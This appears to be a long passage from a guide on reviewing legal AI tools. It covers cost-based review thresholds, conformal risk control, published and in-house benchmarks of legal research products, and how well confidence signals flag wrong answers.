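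The catch rate also depends on the kind of error, and omissions are the hardest to spot. Suppose 10% of research answers omit a controlling case, each missed omission costs $500, and reading the answer catches 5% of these omissions. A $10 reading then prevents an average loss of $2.50 per answer. A second search by another route might cost $30 and catch 70%, which prevents an average loss of $35. The second search is worth paying for, although it costs three times as much as the reading.

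The rule also assumes that someone is free to review the flagged answers. If the tool flags 300 answers and staff can read only 100, starting with the low band catches 24 errors, while reading in random order catches about 11. When errors differ in cost, staff should rank answers by p × d × C instead of by p. A liability cap with a 5% chance of error and $10,000 at stake should come before a notice address with a 30% chance of error and $500 at stake. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes a similar ranking that also accounts for the cost of each review. In its test, this ranking almost tied with ranking by risk alone on one measure and did better on another, but the second result depended on the benchmark's assumptions about which errors a reviewer could act on.

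A team can fall behind even when it has enough hours on average. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model review as a queue in which work arrives at random. The average wait depends on u, the share of the team's time that the work takes up, and grows in proportion to u / (1 − u). Suppose a review takes six minutes on average, with a standard deviation of six minutes. A flagged answer then waits an average of 24 minutes if the team is busy 80% of the time, and almost two hours if it is busy 95% of the time. If work arrives as fast as the team can handle it, the wait grows without limit. Missed errors lengthen the wait further when they come back to the same people as corrections.

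Bartolucci and Vivo also show that a busy reviewer has a reason to check less, because every minute spent on one answer delays all the others. In their model, she lets more low- and medium-risk drafts through and spends less time on those she does check. They derived this mathematically and did not observe reviewers, but an office still can't assume d stays at 80% as the number of flags rises. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), r also depends on the length of the queue when experts are scarce. On the day before a filing deadline, the delay a review causes may matter far more than the reviewer's time.

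Once the cost of a missed error, C, exceeds $1,250, even the high-confidence answers in the example are worth reviewing, so the bands no longer affect which answers to review. At $10,000, reviewing all 1,000 answers is the best of the five options in the table, but the roughly nine errors that the reviewer misses would still cost about $94,000. The office then needs a second check that catches different errors. Averages are also a poor guide when a single mistake could lose a case or end a career, because the savings on the other 999 answers don't repair the damage. Checking every citation in a court filing is safer than estimating C.

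### Conformal risk control

The cost rule needs a reliable estimate of p. Conformal risk control, a statistical method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, avoids this by choosing the threshold directly from answers that people have already marked. An office could use it as follows:

1. Lawyers mark a set of the tool's answers as right or wrong. These answers, say 500 of them, form the calibration set. They should be a fair sample of the work the tool will do later.
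2. The office chooses an error limit, say 2%. At most 2% of all future answers should be both wrong and unreviewed.
3. For each possible threshold, the office counts the wrong answers in the calibration set that would pass. It adds one to this count and divides by 501. It then picks the lowest threshold at which the result, there and at every higher threshold, is no more than 2%. Here, that means at most nine wrong answers pass.
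4. The tool escalates every new answer that scores below this threshold.

If k of n marked answers are wrong and would pass, the general condition is (k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α, where α is the error limit. Adding one to both counts provides a safety margin by treating the next answer as a passed error. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected rate of passed errors then stays within the limit, whatever the quality of the model or its confidence signal.

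A poor signal still reduces coverage, because the method meets the limit by escalating more outputs. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect with a related method for extracting data from financial documents. With a limit of 10%, the models' own confidence signals allowed only 0.1% to 7% of the extracted fields to pass. A better score, which combined image quality, the position of each value on the page and checks on its content, allowed 49% to 72% to pass.

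The 2% limit in the example applies to all answers, including the ones that go to a person. If 300 of the 500 marked answers pass and nine of those are wrong, the error rate is 1.8% across all answers but 3% among those that pass, which is the selective risk. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) explains that the basic method cannot limit selective risk directly, because its proof requires that a higher threshold never increases the measured loss. A higher threshold can remove a correct answer from the group that passes, which raises the error rate among the rest. The paper adapts the method, but the new guarantee holds only as the calibration set becomes very large. With a limit of 15%, the adapted method kept 46.2% of answers in a test of conversational questions and 58.7% in a test of medical ones, with average error rates just under the limit.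 *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a guarantee for calibration sets of ordinary size, but it allows the risk to exceed the limit by an error term.

Even the basic guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes. An office has only one set, which may be an unlucky one. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on software that outlines growths in medical images, with a 10% limit on the share of each growth that the software misses. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many of the splits must have exceeded 10%.

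A related method, conformal prediction, suits review tables with a fixed list of labels. It gives each clause a set of plausible labels instead of one. The answer passes if the set contains only "Yes", but the clause goes to a person if it contains both "Yes" and "No". Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, also use these sets to choose the reviewer, picking the expert with the best record of telling those labels apart. They tested this on images, in one case with simulated experts. A stricter error limit produces larger sets, which means more work for people. As with other confidence signals, an ambiguous clause can still pass.

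All of these guarantees depend on new cases resembling the ones in the calibration set. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability, meaning that the marked answers and the next one were equally likely to have come in any order. A new statute violates this assumption. Suppose lawyers marked the 500 answers in spring, and a law that took effect in July changed the notice period for ending certain contracts. The tool may continue to state the old period with 95% confidence. That answer was right in spring and helped to justify the threshold. Now it is wrong, but it still passes because the score doesn't reflect the change in the law.

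A new type of contract also violates the assumption, because the documents may be harder even if the law is the same. Outputs scored at 95% may contain far fewer errors on short confidentiality agreements than on construction contracts with 20 schedules. A new model can also change what the scores mean. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that, in tests on medical images, the guarantee failed when the images came from a different source, and also when only the mix of diagnoses changed. In contract review, a batch with many more one-sided agreements than usual could have the same effect.

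Angelopoulos and colleagues give an upper bound on the damage, but it is too loose to be reassuring. The bound adds up the differences between each marked case and the new one, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If 500 marked cases each differ from the new one by 0.001, the guaranteed limit rises from 2% to 52%.

The error limit can also hold overall but fail for a rare kind of case. In Saka's data, the court found no violation in only about 10% of cases. Even with 1,000 cases, the limit failed for this group in 46% of the random splits. An office that cares most about an unusual clause should mark enough examples of that clause and set a separate threshold for it.

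The same applies after a change in the law. The office needs newly marked answers on the points that changed, and until it has them, it should send every answer on those points to a person. With a limit of 2%, the method cannot let any answer pass until lawyers have marked at least 49, even if every marked answer is right.

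## Testing a platform's limits before relying on it

The cost rule and conformal risk control both need answers that lawyers have already marked, and an office still choosing a platform has none. Professional rules also call for lawyers to understand a tool's limits. The office can start with published tests, but researchers have tested only some of the products on sale, and vendors have changed most of those since, so it also needs a test built from its own work.

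### Independent tests of commercial products

Magesh and colleagues ran the best-known early test and published the final version in a journal in 2025. They asked each product more than 200 questions and checked by hand whether the answer was right and whether the cited sources supported it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated on 43%.

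The study's first version covered only the Practical Law tool from Thomson Reuters, and the company objected that its Westlaw tool was the right one for general legal research. The researchers replied that the company had refused them access to it. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the Westlaw tool did worse than the Practical Law one.

The rates may also overstate errors in ordinary work, because some of the questions contained traps. Williams calls the study a snapshot of a few products on one set of questions, and notes that it did not separate the results by jurisdiction or type of document.

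In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested the same two companies on a narrower task, using their features for comparing laws across all 50 US states. They asked 1,647 yes/no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from a person's unemployment benefits. Westlaw's tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%, while random guessing would get 50%.

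Westlaw's tool found 91% of the laws that existed, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong, so its users should open the cited section behind every "yes". Lexis+ AI gave far fewer wrong "yes" answers but missed 71% of the laws, so its users should search again after every "no".

These scores are probably somewhat too low. The answer key came from US Department of Labor attorneys, who had missed some laws. The team discovered this while checking the apparent errors of STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped to build. The corrections raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. The team did not check the commercial tools' errors as thoroughly, so some of Westlaw's 596 false alarms may have been correct. Westlaw's tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the team had to leave out background that it gave the other systems.

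Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems, has tested other products. Its *Vals Legal AI Report* of February 2025 assessed CoCounsel, Harvey Assistant, Vincent AI and Oliver on seven tasks, such as summarising documents and extracting data. Its October 2025 follow-up on legal research, *VLAIR*, compared Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage with ChatGPT and with lawyers who used no generative AI. Law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers, and lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing their source.

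When the products gave an answer, the legal ones averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, and scored six points higher for the quality of their sources. Graders awarded up to three points for accuracy, and an answer with minor errors still earned two, so the 80% is an average of points, not the share of answers that were right. The questions also named the jurisdiction or kind of law to search, so the tools skipped a step where they often go wrong. On the 14 questions that involved several jurisdictions, scores were 14 points lower on average.

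Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that the biggest suppliers were missing from the research report. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part but then did not want its results published. Lexis+ AI had already withdrawn from the February report. The published scores therefore cover only vendors that agreed to publication, and may overstate how well the market as a whole performs.

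Vendors' own comparisons are even weaker evidence. Ivo (2026), which makes contract-review software, announced that its product had scored 4.52 out of 10 on 19 contracts, against 3.50 for Claude for Word and 4.56 for a lawyer. Ivo's press release describes the study as independent, but 19 contracts is a very small sample, and a buyer might reasonably worry about a scale on which even the lawyer earned less than half the points. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026) reports a perfect score for the company's system on 200 practice questions for the bar exam. Such questions have clear facts and one right answer, which clients' questions often lack.

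### Why a low error rate per claim can mislead

A score also depends on what the testers count. Das and colleagues counted errors, including unsupported statements, both per claim (a single checkable statement) and per answer. They tested eight research systems, none of them commercial products, on 317 questions about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code. Each system combined one of four language models with either BM25, which searches by matching words, or E5, which searches by similarity of meaning.

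Four of the systems show the range of results on the GDPR:

| System | Claims per answer | Wrong claims | Answers with a wrong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| E5 + Mixtral-8x7B | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% |
| E5 + Llama-3.1-8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% |

The first system got 98.5% of its claims right, yet one answer in five contained an error. The reason is the length of the answers. If a share c of claims is wrong, an answer has m claims, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in an answer is

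1 − (1 − c)^m

With c = 1.5% and m = 17.9, this comes to about 24%. The actual figure was 20% (30 of 149 answers), a little lower because the errors clustered, with half of the faulty answers containing more than one. The system with Mixtral made three times as many errors per claim but had almost the same share of faulty answers, because its answers were a third as long.

On the civil code, BM25 with GPT-5 was again the best system, with errors in 8.3% of answers, and BM25 with Llama was the worst, with errors in 45.8%. A buyer who is told a tool is "98% accurate" should ask whether the figure refers to claims or answers, and how long the answers are. Short answers aren't necessarily safer, because they may leave out an exception, and neither rate counts omissions.

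Das and colleagues also tested six of the systems on 142 new questions written by an outside legal expert. They conclude that the earlier pattern held, but the ranking of the best systems changed. The share of faulty answers from BM25 with GPT-5 on the civil code rose from 8% to 34%. E5 with GPT-4 now had the lowest rates on both bodies of law, at 4% and 8.5%. An office that had chosen the top system on the original benchmark would have chosen the wrong one for this expert's questions.

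The change was especially large for questions with a false premise. One of them asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it does not. BM25 with GPT-5 made no errors on the 13 false-premise questions in the original benchmark. On the outside expert's false-premise questions, it hallucinated in 31% of its answers about the GDPR and 32% of those about the civil code. The first result was not strong evidence, because a system that fails on 10% of such questions has a one-in-four chance of answering 13 without an error.

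The gap between getting parts of a task right and getting the whole task right is even wider for longer tasks. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark checks a system's work on a legal matter against a list of criteria. According to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), the best plain model in a June test met about 83% of the individual criteria. In October the leading system met every criterion in only about a quarter of the matters, up from 7% for the leader in May. The top model scores 55.77% on Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, which also requires a response to meet every criterion. A language model grades the responses, so grading mistakes affect the score too.

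### Results for models that vendors have replaced

Magesh and colleagues used GPT-4, and the newest model Das and colleagues tested was GPT-5. OpenAI has since released newer models, including GPT-5.5. On 1 October 2026, Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* ranked Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon as the top three models for legal reasoning, each with about 88%. The error rates from these studies may not apply to current tools, but Williams notes that hallucination rates have not fallen steadily from one generation to the next, so a newer model is not always safer.

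A model's leaderboard score is no substitute for testing the platform that uses it, because the software around the model can change the results. *Parthenon Law* (2026) ran the same models on Harvey's benchmark with and without its own added software. GPT-5.5 completed 3.8% of matters without the software and 11% with it. The software made almost no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### A test that a firm can run

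A firm can build a test of 100 questions from its own closed files. The mix below is one possibility.

| Questions | How to prepare them | What a correct response does |
|---|---|---|
| 60 ordinary questions | Draw them at random from past work | Gives the right answer and the authorities it needs |
| 10 with a false premise | Put a wrong assumption into a real question | Corrects the assumption |
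| 10 on changed law | Ask about a repealed statute or an overruled case | States the current rule and when it changed |
| 10 with a missing document | Remove a schedule or amendment that holds the answer | Names what is missing and does not guess |
| 10 on several jurisdictions | Ask for a comparison, or leave the governing law out | Keeps the laws apart, or asks which one applies |

The Vals research study shows why questions about changed law are worth including. One question asked how many states required hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance. The answer key listed three as of March 2025, including Colorado, whose law was due to expire on 1 July. None of the legal products identified Colorado, so none could report the repeal. By the time the testers collected the responses in July, the correct number had dropped to two. Testers therefore need to date the answer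 key and check it again before each run.

Graders need a rule for marking the missing-document questions before the test begins. In the same study, ChatGPT sometimes reported that it could not find a law and then answered from its general knowledge. The study's graders gave partial credit for some of these responses. A firm that wants doubtful answers to reach a person may prefer to fail any response that replaces the missing information with a guess, even if the guess is correct.

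Before the first run, a lawyer writes down the correct answers and the authorities each must cite. If the platform can search the firm's own files, an administrator should block the memos that contain the answers, or the tool may copy the answers from them. The firm also records the date, sources, instructions and model, if the platform shows which model it uses. The tests should use the same settings as the real work.

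Someone other than the person who wants to buy the tool should grade the answers, ideally without knowing which product produced each one. Vals AI had at least two people grade each response and had a third person review any score of zero. Graders should open each cited authority instead of checking only that it exists. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a source has to support the claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the proceedings, so a real case from the wrong state would fail this check.

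Errors then need a severity grade, because a wrong page number and a missed filing deadline should not count the same. Three grades are probably enough:

- Minor: a reader can correct it without changing the advice.
- Serious: the advice is wrong or incomplete, but ordinary review should stop it.
- Critical: it could lose a claim, miss a deadline or mislead a court.

Williams points out that existing studies measure how often tools fail but not how serious the failures are or how likely people are to catch them. A firm can collect some of this evidence itself. If a colleague reviews the answers before seeing the key, the share of errors she finds gives a first estimate of d, the catch rate in the cost rule. But she will know it is a test and may read more carefully than usual.

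The firm should decide what counts as a pass before it sees any results. It might, for example, allow the tool for first drafts if there are no critical errors among the 60 ordinary questions, and ban it for multi-state questions if it fails three of the ten. A single pass mark for the whole test would hide differences in how well the tool handles each type of question.

The firm should repeat the test after every model update and compare the results question by question. An increase from three errors to five could be due to chance, but if three of the five are new errors on changed law, somebody should look at them anyway. Vendors don't always announce updates, so a monthly run of 20 questions is a useful backup. Once the firm has rewritten its instructions to correct the tool's answer to a question, that question is no longer a fair test and has to be replaced.

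Marking 100 answers costs $10,000 at 20 minutes per answer and $300 an hour. A small office can instead ask ten questions in a field it knows well, which may reveal a serious weakness but cannot show that the error rate is low.

A court or legal aid office that tests a tool for the public should use questions in the public's own words, spelling mistakes included. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that legal benchmarks use questions that experts have already cleaned up, while people representing themselves leave out facts, bury them in a long story or assume the wrong law. In a small experiment with exam questions, three models did worse after the researchers added such flaws. The court or office should also check whether the tool refers people to human help. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports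 that 23 models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for referring users to local services.

### How much a small sample can show

Suppose the tool makes no errors on the 60 ordinary questions. Its true error rate could still be close to 5%. If the rate is p, the chance of 60 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^60. The highest rate that still gives this result a 5% chance is the solution of

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05

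which is p = 4.9%. A shortcut is to divide three by the number of questions, which gives 3/60, or 5%.

If the tool makes three errors in 60, the observed error rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 14%, a range called a 95% confidence interval. If the true rate were 1%, three or more errors would occur in only about 2.5% of such tests. Three or fewer would be just as rare if the true rate were 14%.

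| Result | Error rates that remain plausible |
|---|---|
| 0 errors in 10 | up to 26% |
| 0 errors in 60 | up to 4.9% |
| 0 errors in 149 | up to 2% |
| 0 errors in 299 | up to 1% |
| 3 errors in 60 | about 1% to 14% |
| 15 errors in 300 | about 3% to 8% |

The first row applies to each group of ten trap questions. A tool that accepts one false premise in four could still respond correctly to all ten false-premise questions, so these groups can expose a weakness but can't rule one out. The overall error rate should also exclude trap questions, because they are much more common in the test than in daily work.

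A firm needs 149 error-free answers here to be 95% confident that the particular tool it tested meets a 2% error limit. Conformal risk control needs only 49 for the same limit, because its guarantee holds only on average.

These figures assume that the questions are independent and a random sample of the work. Asking 20 questions three times each is a good way to see whether the answers vary, but the sample size is still 20. Sixty answers about three contracts are also much weaker evidence than 60 answers about 60 contracts, because one badly scanned document can spoil 20 answers.

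### What such a test misses

A test can easily miss rare errors. If a tool invents a deadline in one answer out of 100, a 60-question test has a 55% chance of missing the problem.

The test can catch an omission only if the answer key includes the omitted item. The Department of Labor's attorneys spend over six months a year on their survey, yet they missed laws in several states, so a firm's old memo may well omit a case too if used as the answer key. When the tool cites an authority that is not in the key, the grader should read that authority before marking the answer wrong.

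Testing on closed files also gives little indication of how the platform will handle a new practice area or a statute that nobody at the firm has worked with. Single questions do not test long conversations, in which a user adds facts or pushes back against a correct answer. Williams adds that a model's performance can change even while its name stays the same, so a good test result may stop being valid without anyone noticing.

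Statistical methods suit document review, where software sorts a fixed set of documents, but he also makes the more basic objection that they do not apply to generated text, because each text is unique. This goes too far for research questions, since a firm can draw them at random and count the wrong answers. He is right about the individual document, however, because a lawyer who knows that her tool fails on 3% of questions still does not know whether the brief on her desk is one of the failures.

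## Whether confidence signals identify wrong answers

The cost rule above saves work only if a confidence signal ranks wrong answers below right ones. Researchers have tested several signals on legal questions, and the easiest to obtain, a confidence percentage that the model generates for its own answer, has done badly.

### Where the numbers come from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose it produces the label "Not mentioned" as two tokens, with probabilities of 90% and 50%. For an answer with L tokens, the average negative log-probability is

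−(log p₁ + … + log p_L) / L

Here it is 0.40, and a higher value means more uncertainty. Another measure, the maximum, uses only the least likely token and is 0.69.

These numbers reflect wording as well as substance. If a model splits its probability between "30 days" and "thirty days", each looks uncertain even though they mean the same thing. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that these measures also vary with the length of the answer. They can't distinguish gaps in what the model learned from uncertainty in the question itself.

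When a user asks a chatbot how sure it is, the percentage it gives is generated text, like the rest of its output. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that training teaches a model how people talk about their confidence, which is different from how often they are right.

Users can also ask the same question several times and count the answers. If 14 of 20 runs favour one party, the stability is 14/20, or 70%. Semantic entropy extends the idea to free text. Software groups the answers that mean the same thing and computes

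−(q₁ log q₁ + … + q_K log q_K)

where q₁ to q_K are the shares of answers in each group. If eight of ten runs give a notice period of 30 days, in whatever words, and two give ten days, the entropy is 0.50. It is zero if all ten agree, even if all ten are wrong.

Comparing different models can catch some of these repeated mistakes. If two models are each wrong on 10% of questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1%. But models are trained on much of the same text, so both are wrong more often than that.

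### Temperature changes repeatability, not accuracy

At a temperature of T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model gives "30" a probability of 60% and "10" a probability of 40%. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "30" rises to 69%, and at 0.1 it rises to 98%. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token. If the correct answer is ten days, a low temperature makes the model wrong nearly every time instead of 60% of the time, and it hides the disagreement between repeated runs.

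Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee repeatable answers. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, asked three models 500 hard questions 20 times each at this setting. The questions came from US appeals on which the judges had split, and the model had to say which party should win. Claude 3.5 did not always pick the same party on 10.6% of the questions, compared with 43.0% for GPT-4o and 50.4% for Gemini 1.5. The models are proprietary, so the researchers could only guess at the reasons, such as small differences in arithmetic between servers. All three models are now old, but users should still save any answer they may need again.

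*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared temperatures for 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. In 40% of them, a temperature above zero gave the best overall accuracy. For most of the models, a temperature of zero could raise the rate of fabricated answers. The differences were modest, and choosing a better model or giving it less text at once mattered more.

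### Token probabilities on contract questions

The most detailed test of token probabilities in contract review used open models, which an organisation can run on its own computers. In *Breaking Bureaucracy*, Baratov, van Stein and Verberne (2026) wanted models for government inspectors, who can't send confidential files to an outside company. They gave ten models 123 contracts and 17 statements about each, or 2,091 questions. Each model had to label whether the contract supported the statement, contradicted it or did not mention the point, and it wrote a short explanation before the label.

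The team ran every model three times and compared the label's token probabilities in right and wrong answers. The last column lists the correct labels for which these probabilities were significantly lower in wrong answers in all three runs.

| Model | Accuracy | Labels for which the signal worked |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 26B | 81.2% | None |
| Qwen-3.5 27B | 79.3% | Supported, not mentioned |
| Qwen-3.6 35B | 76.0% | None |
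| Qwen-3.5 9B | 75.9% | Not mentioned |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 74.6% | All three |
| Qwen-3.5 4B | 74.1% | Supported, not mentioned |
| Ministral-3 14B | 72.0% | Not mentioned |
| Gemma-4 E2B | 68.8% | All three |
| Ministral-3 8B | 68.2% | None |
| Ministral-3 3B | 57.5% | None |

Gemma-4 26B, the most accurate of the ten models, had no reliable confidence signal, although two small, less accurate models did. An office that chose Gemma for its accuracy would get fewer errors but have no tested way to find them. An office with enough labelled contracts could instead train an older type of model. The one the team trained this way was 86.9% accurate, higher than any of the ten.

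For Gemma-4 E4B, the effect sizes imply that measured doubt was higher for the wrong answer than for the right one in roughly 65% to 89% of pairs, depending on the label. This is useful, but far from enough to separate wrong answers cleanly from right ones. A failed test also doesn't rule out a signal. Contradictions were rare in the data, so the test could have missed a modest signal there.

The usefulness of a confidence signal also depends on which part of the answer an office measures. When the team averaged confidence over Gemma-4 E2B's whole response, including the explanation, the signal disappeared, and wrong answers often had slightly higher confidence than right ones. The explanation may also weaken the signal from the label, though the team did not test this. Once the model has written that the contract supports the statement, it is likely to give the matching label a high probability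 whether or not the explanation is right.

Changing the temperature between 0.1 and 0.5 moved no model's accuracy by more than about one percentage point. Scores for finding contradictions moved more, probably because there were so few contradictions to find. On a separate set of questions about wills, Qwen-3.6 35B, not Gemma-4 26B, was the most accurate, so the accuracy ranking depended on the type of document.

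### High confidence in wrong answers

In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested the confidence AI systems state in their answers on Indian contract law. In early 2026 they gave 60 short cases to ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, Meta AI through WhatsApp and the free version of Perplexity. Each system had to give a verdict, the statute behind it and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

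The high-confidence error rate is the share of all cases in which the verdict was wrong and the score was 9 or 10. Meta AI had the highest rate, at 31.7%. Because the rate is calculated over all 60 cases, it understates how poorly the score worked as a filter. The last column below shows how many errors an office would have sent to a person if it had escalated every answer with a score below 9.

| System | Wrong verdicts | Wrong with a score of 9 or 10 | High-confidence error rate | Errors escalated |
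|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 7 | 4 | 6.7% | 3 |
| Perplexity | 14 | 9 | 15.0% | 5 |
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 | 31.7% | 0 |

All 19 of Meta AI's errors came with near-maximum confidence. One concerned a 2018 amendment on when courts must order a party to perform a contract. Whether the amendment applies to older contracts is a difficult question, because in 2024 the Supreme Court of India recalled its 2022 ruling on the point. Meta AI presented the matter as settled and rated its confidence 10 out of 10. Perplexity invented a seven-day period to cure a breach where the statute requires 30 days' notice.

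John and colleagues suspect that the large number of older judgments outweighs the new statute in the models' answers, but they acknowledge that they could not inspect the systems to confirm this. The accuracy figures support the explanation only weakly, because each system got one more case wrong among the ten on the amendment and related recent law than among the ten on damages and contract terms. The prompt may also have inflated the scores, because it told the systems to act as a senior jurist and give a definitive verdict. Such a prompt is unsuitable for a lawyer who wants doubtful answers flagged.

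Readers may not catch the errors that a tool presents with misplaced confidence. John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students, of whom 79% had seen a fabricated citation and 53% checked AI output only "sometimes". Most (71%) had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI, although 82% knew that filing invented cases could lead to contempt proceedings. Students who had seen fake citations several times rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. The sample was not random, and the survey can't show whether seeing fake citations causes people to check more or careful people find more of them.

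General tests of stated confidence have produced results similar to those of the Indian study. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) used the Brier score to grade 15 leading models on 200 multiple-choice questions, none of them about law. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, so lower is better. A wrong answer at 90% confidence scores 0.81 and a right one scores 0.01. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several scored worse than random guessing with suitably low confidence would have. A good result on a legal leaderboard therefore does not show that a model's stated confidence is reliable.

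Part of the problem may be how models produce the confidence figure. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models have a fairly well-calibrated internal signal of accuracy, but the percentage they state is almost unrelated to it. Users of a commercial chatbot can't read that signal because they don't have access to the model's internal workings. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models stated near-maximum confidence in over 90% of answers, whether right or wrong. Token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones considerably better.

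### Agreement between runs

In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's tests, Claude 3.5 gave the same answer in all 20 runs on 447 of the 500 questions, yet it agreed with the real court only 53% of the time overall. At least two in five of its stable answers therefore went against the court. The cases were close, and the losing side had persuaded at least one judge, so "wrong" is a harsh word for some of those answers. But the stability of an answer is almost no help to a client who needs to know what the court will do.

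An unstable answer is more informative. A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed because the model gave the arguments different weight, for example on whether an advertising restriction went further than necessary. When an answer flips, the legal question may therefore be close, or the model may have made an error.

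The flips also depended heavily on the model. Only 24 questions were unstable in all three models, although that is about twice the 11 or 12 that chance alone would produce. Most close questions thus looked settled to a user who asked them repeatedly in just one model.

Developers can run a model many times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measure how much the prediction varies. When Santosh and colleagues did this on human rights cases, it consistently gave better confidence estimates than a single probability. Larger models were more accurate but tended to be overconfident. Among the smaller legal models, those initially trained on more of the court's own judgments gave less reliable confidence estimates, so a vendor's claim of specialised legal training is no evidence of calibration. The models were all small classifiers, and users of commercial tools can't copy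 the method because they can't switch off parts of a network.

### Agreement between models

Models agree with each other too often for one to serve as an independent check on another. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's three models agreed with each other on 70% to 79% of answers but with the courts on only 46% to 54%. A summary that favoured one side could have led all three to the same answer.

In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested agreement on a narrower task that suits it better. Each of 5,314 questions gave a passage from a US court opinion with the description of a cited case removed, and the model had to pick the right description from a list. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the right description with a similar one from another case, so that "none of these" became the correct answer. General language models picked a description anyway in 38% to 86% of these questions. For one passage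 about remedies, all six general models chose the same wrong case.

Demir also tried decision models, a new type of software that returns a probability for each option instead of text. TypeSafe released the first, Jev, in September 2026. When a question had no correct description, Jev picked a wrong one 30% of the time, compared with 61% for another decision model. Accepting the best general model's answer only when a decision model agreed halved its wrong citations.

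Checking answers with a second model means more human review. Jev chose "none" on 26% of the questions that had a right answer, so if Jev were the second model, at least 26% of those questions would go to a person. Whether the extra review is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong citation does, and Demir found no empirical estimate of that in legal research.

A threshold can also be applied directly to the decision models' probabilities. In pairs of questions where only one included a correct description, the models assigned "none" a higher probability on the question without one in 73% to 89% of pairs. But Demir cites other tests in which such models gave too high a probability to the option they ranked highest, and their calibration shifted when the question was reworded.

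A second request to the same model can help if the task changes from answering to checking. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) found this with contradictory facts in tax cases.

### Combining several measures

Saka tested whether combining weak signals helps, using human rights judgments. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored how strongly each paragraph of the facts pointed to a violation, and Saka then used several formulas to merge the scores into one probability for the case.

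The merged scores did not rank cases better. GPT-5.5's own probability ranked a case with a violation above one without in 85% of pairs, compared with 78% for the merged score. A simple count of words, with no language model, did so in 83% to 84%. Merging also made calibration much worse. For Claude, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 16 to 46 percentage points.

One of Saka's cases shows how this happened. The court had found violations in 90% of the cases used for training, and one formula started from that figure. A paragraph that Claude scored at 70% fell below it, so the formula counted the paragraph as evidence and divided the odds of a violation by about four. Claude estimated 70% for the whole case, but the formula multiplied the evidence from nine paragraphs and produced 12%, although the court had found a violation. Another formula, Dempster–Shafer, was wrong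 on about three-quarters of the cases it was most confident about, and Saka removed it.

Saka argues that the combination is still valuable for deciding which cases a person should review. With Claude, it reduced the errors that escaped review from 7.3% to 4.7% of all cases. But it also let only 21.5% of cases skip review, compared with 50.6% for Claude's own probability. The error rate among unreviewed cases works out at about 22% with the combination and 14% without it. A firm could have sent more cases to review by raising the threshold on Claude's probability alone, so the extra mathematics is hard to justify.

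### Checking a signal before setting a threshold

An office can test whether a confidence signal identifies wrong answers by using answers its lawyers have already marked right or wrong. In a hypothetical example, the office has 300 such answers, 30 of them wrong, and asks the tool each question five times in separate chats.

| Result of the five runs | Answers | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
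| All agree | 240 | 12 | 5% |
| At least one differs | 60 | 18 | 30% |

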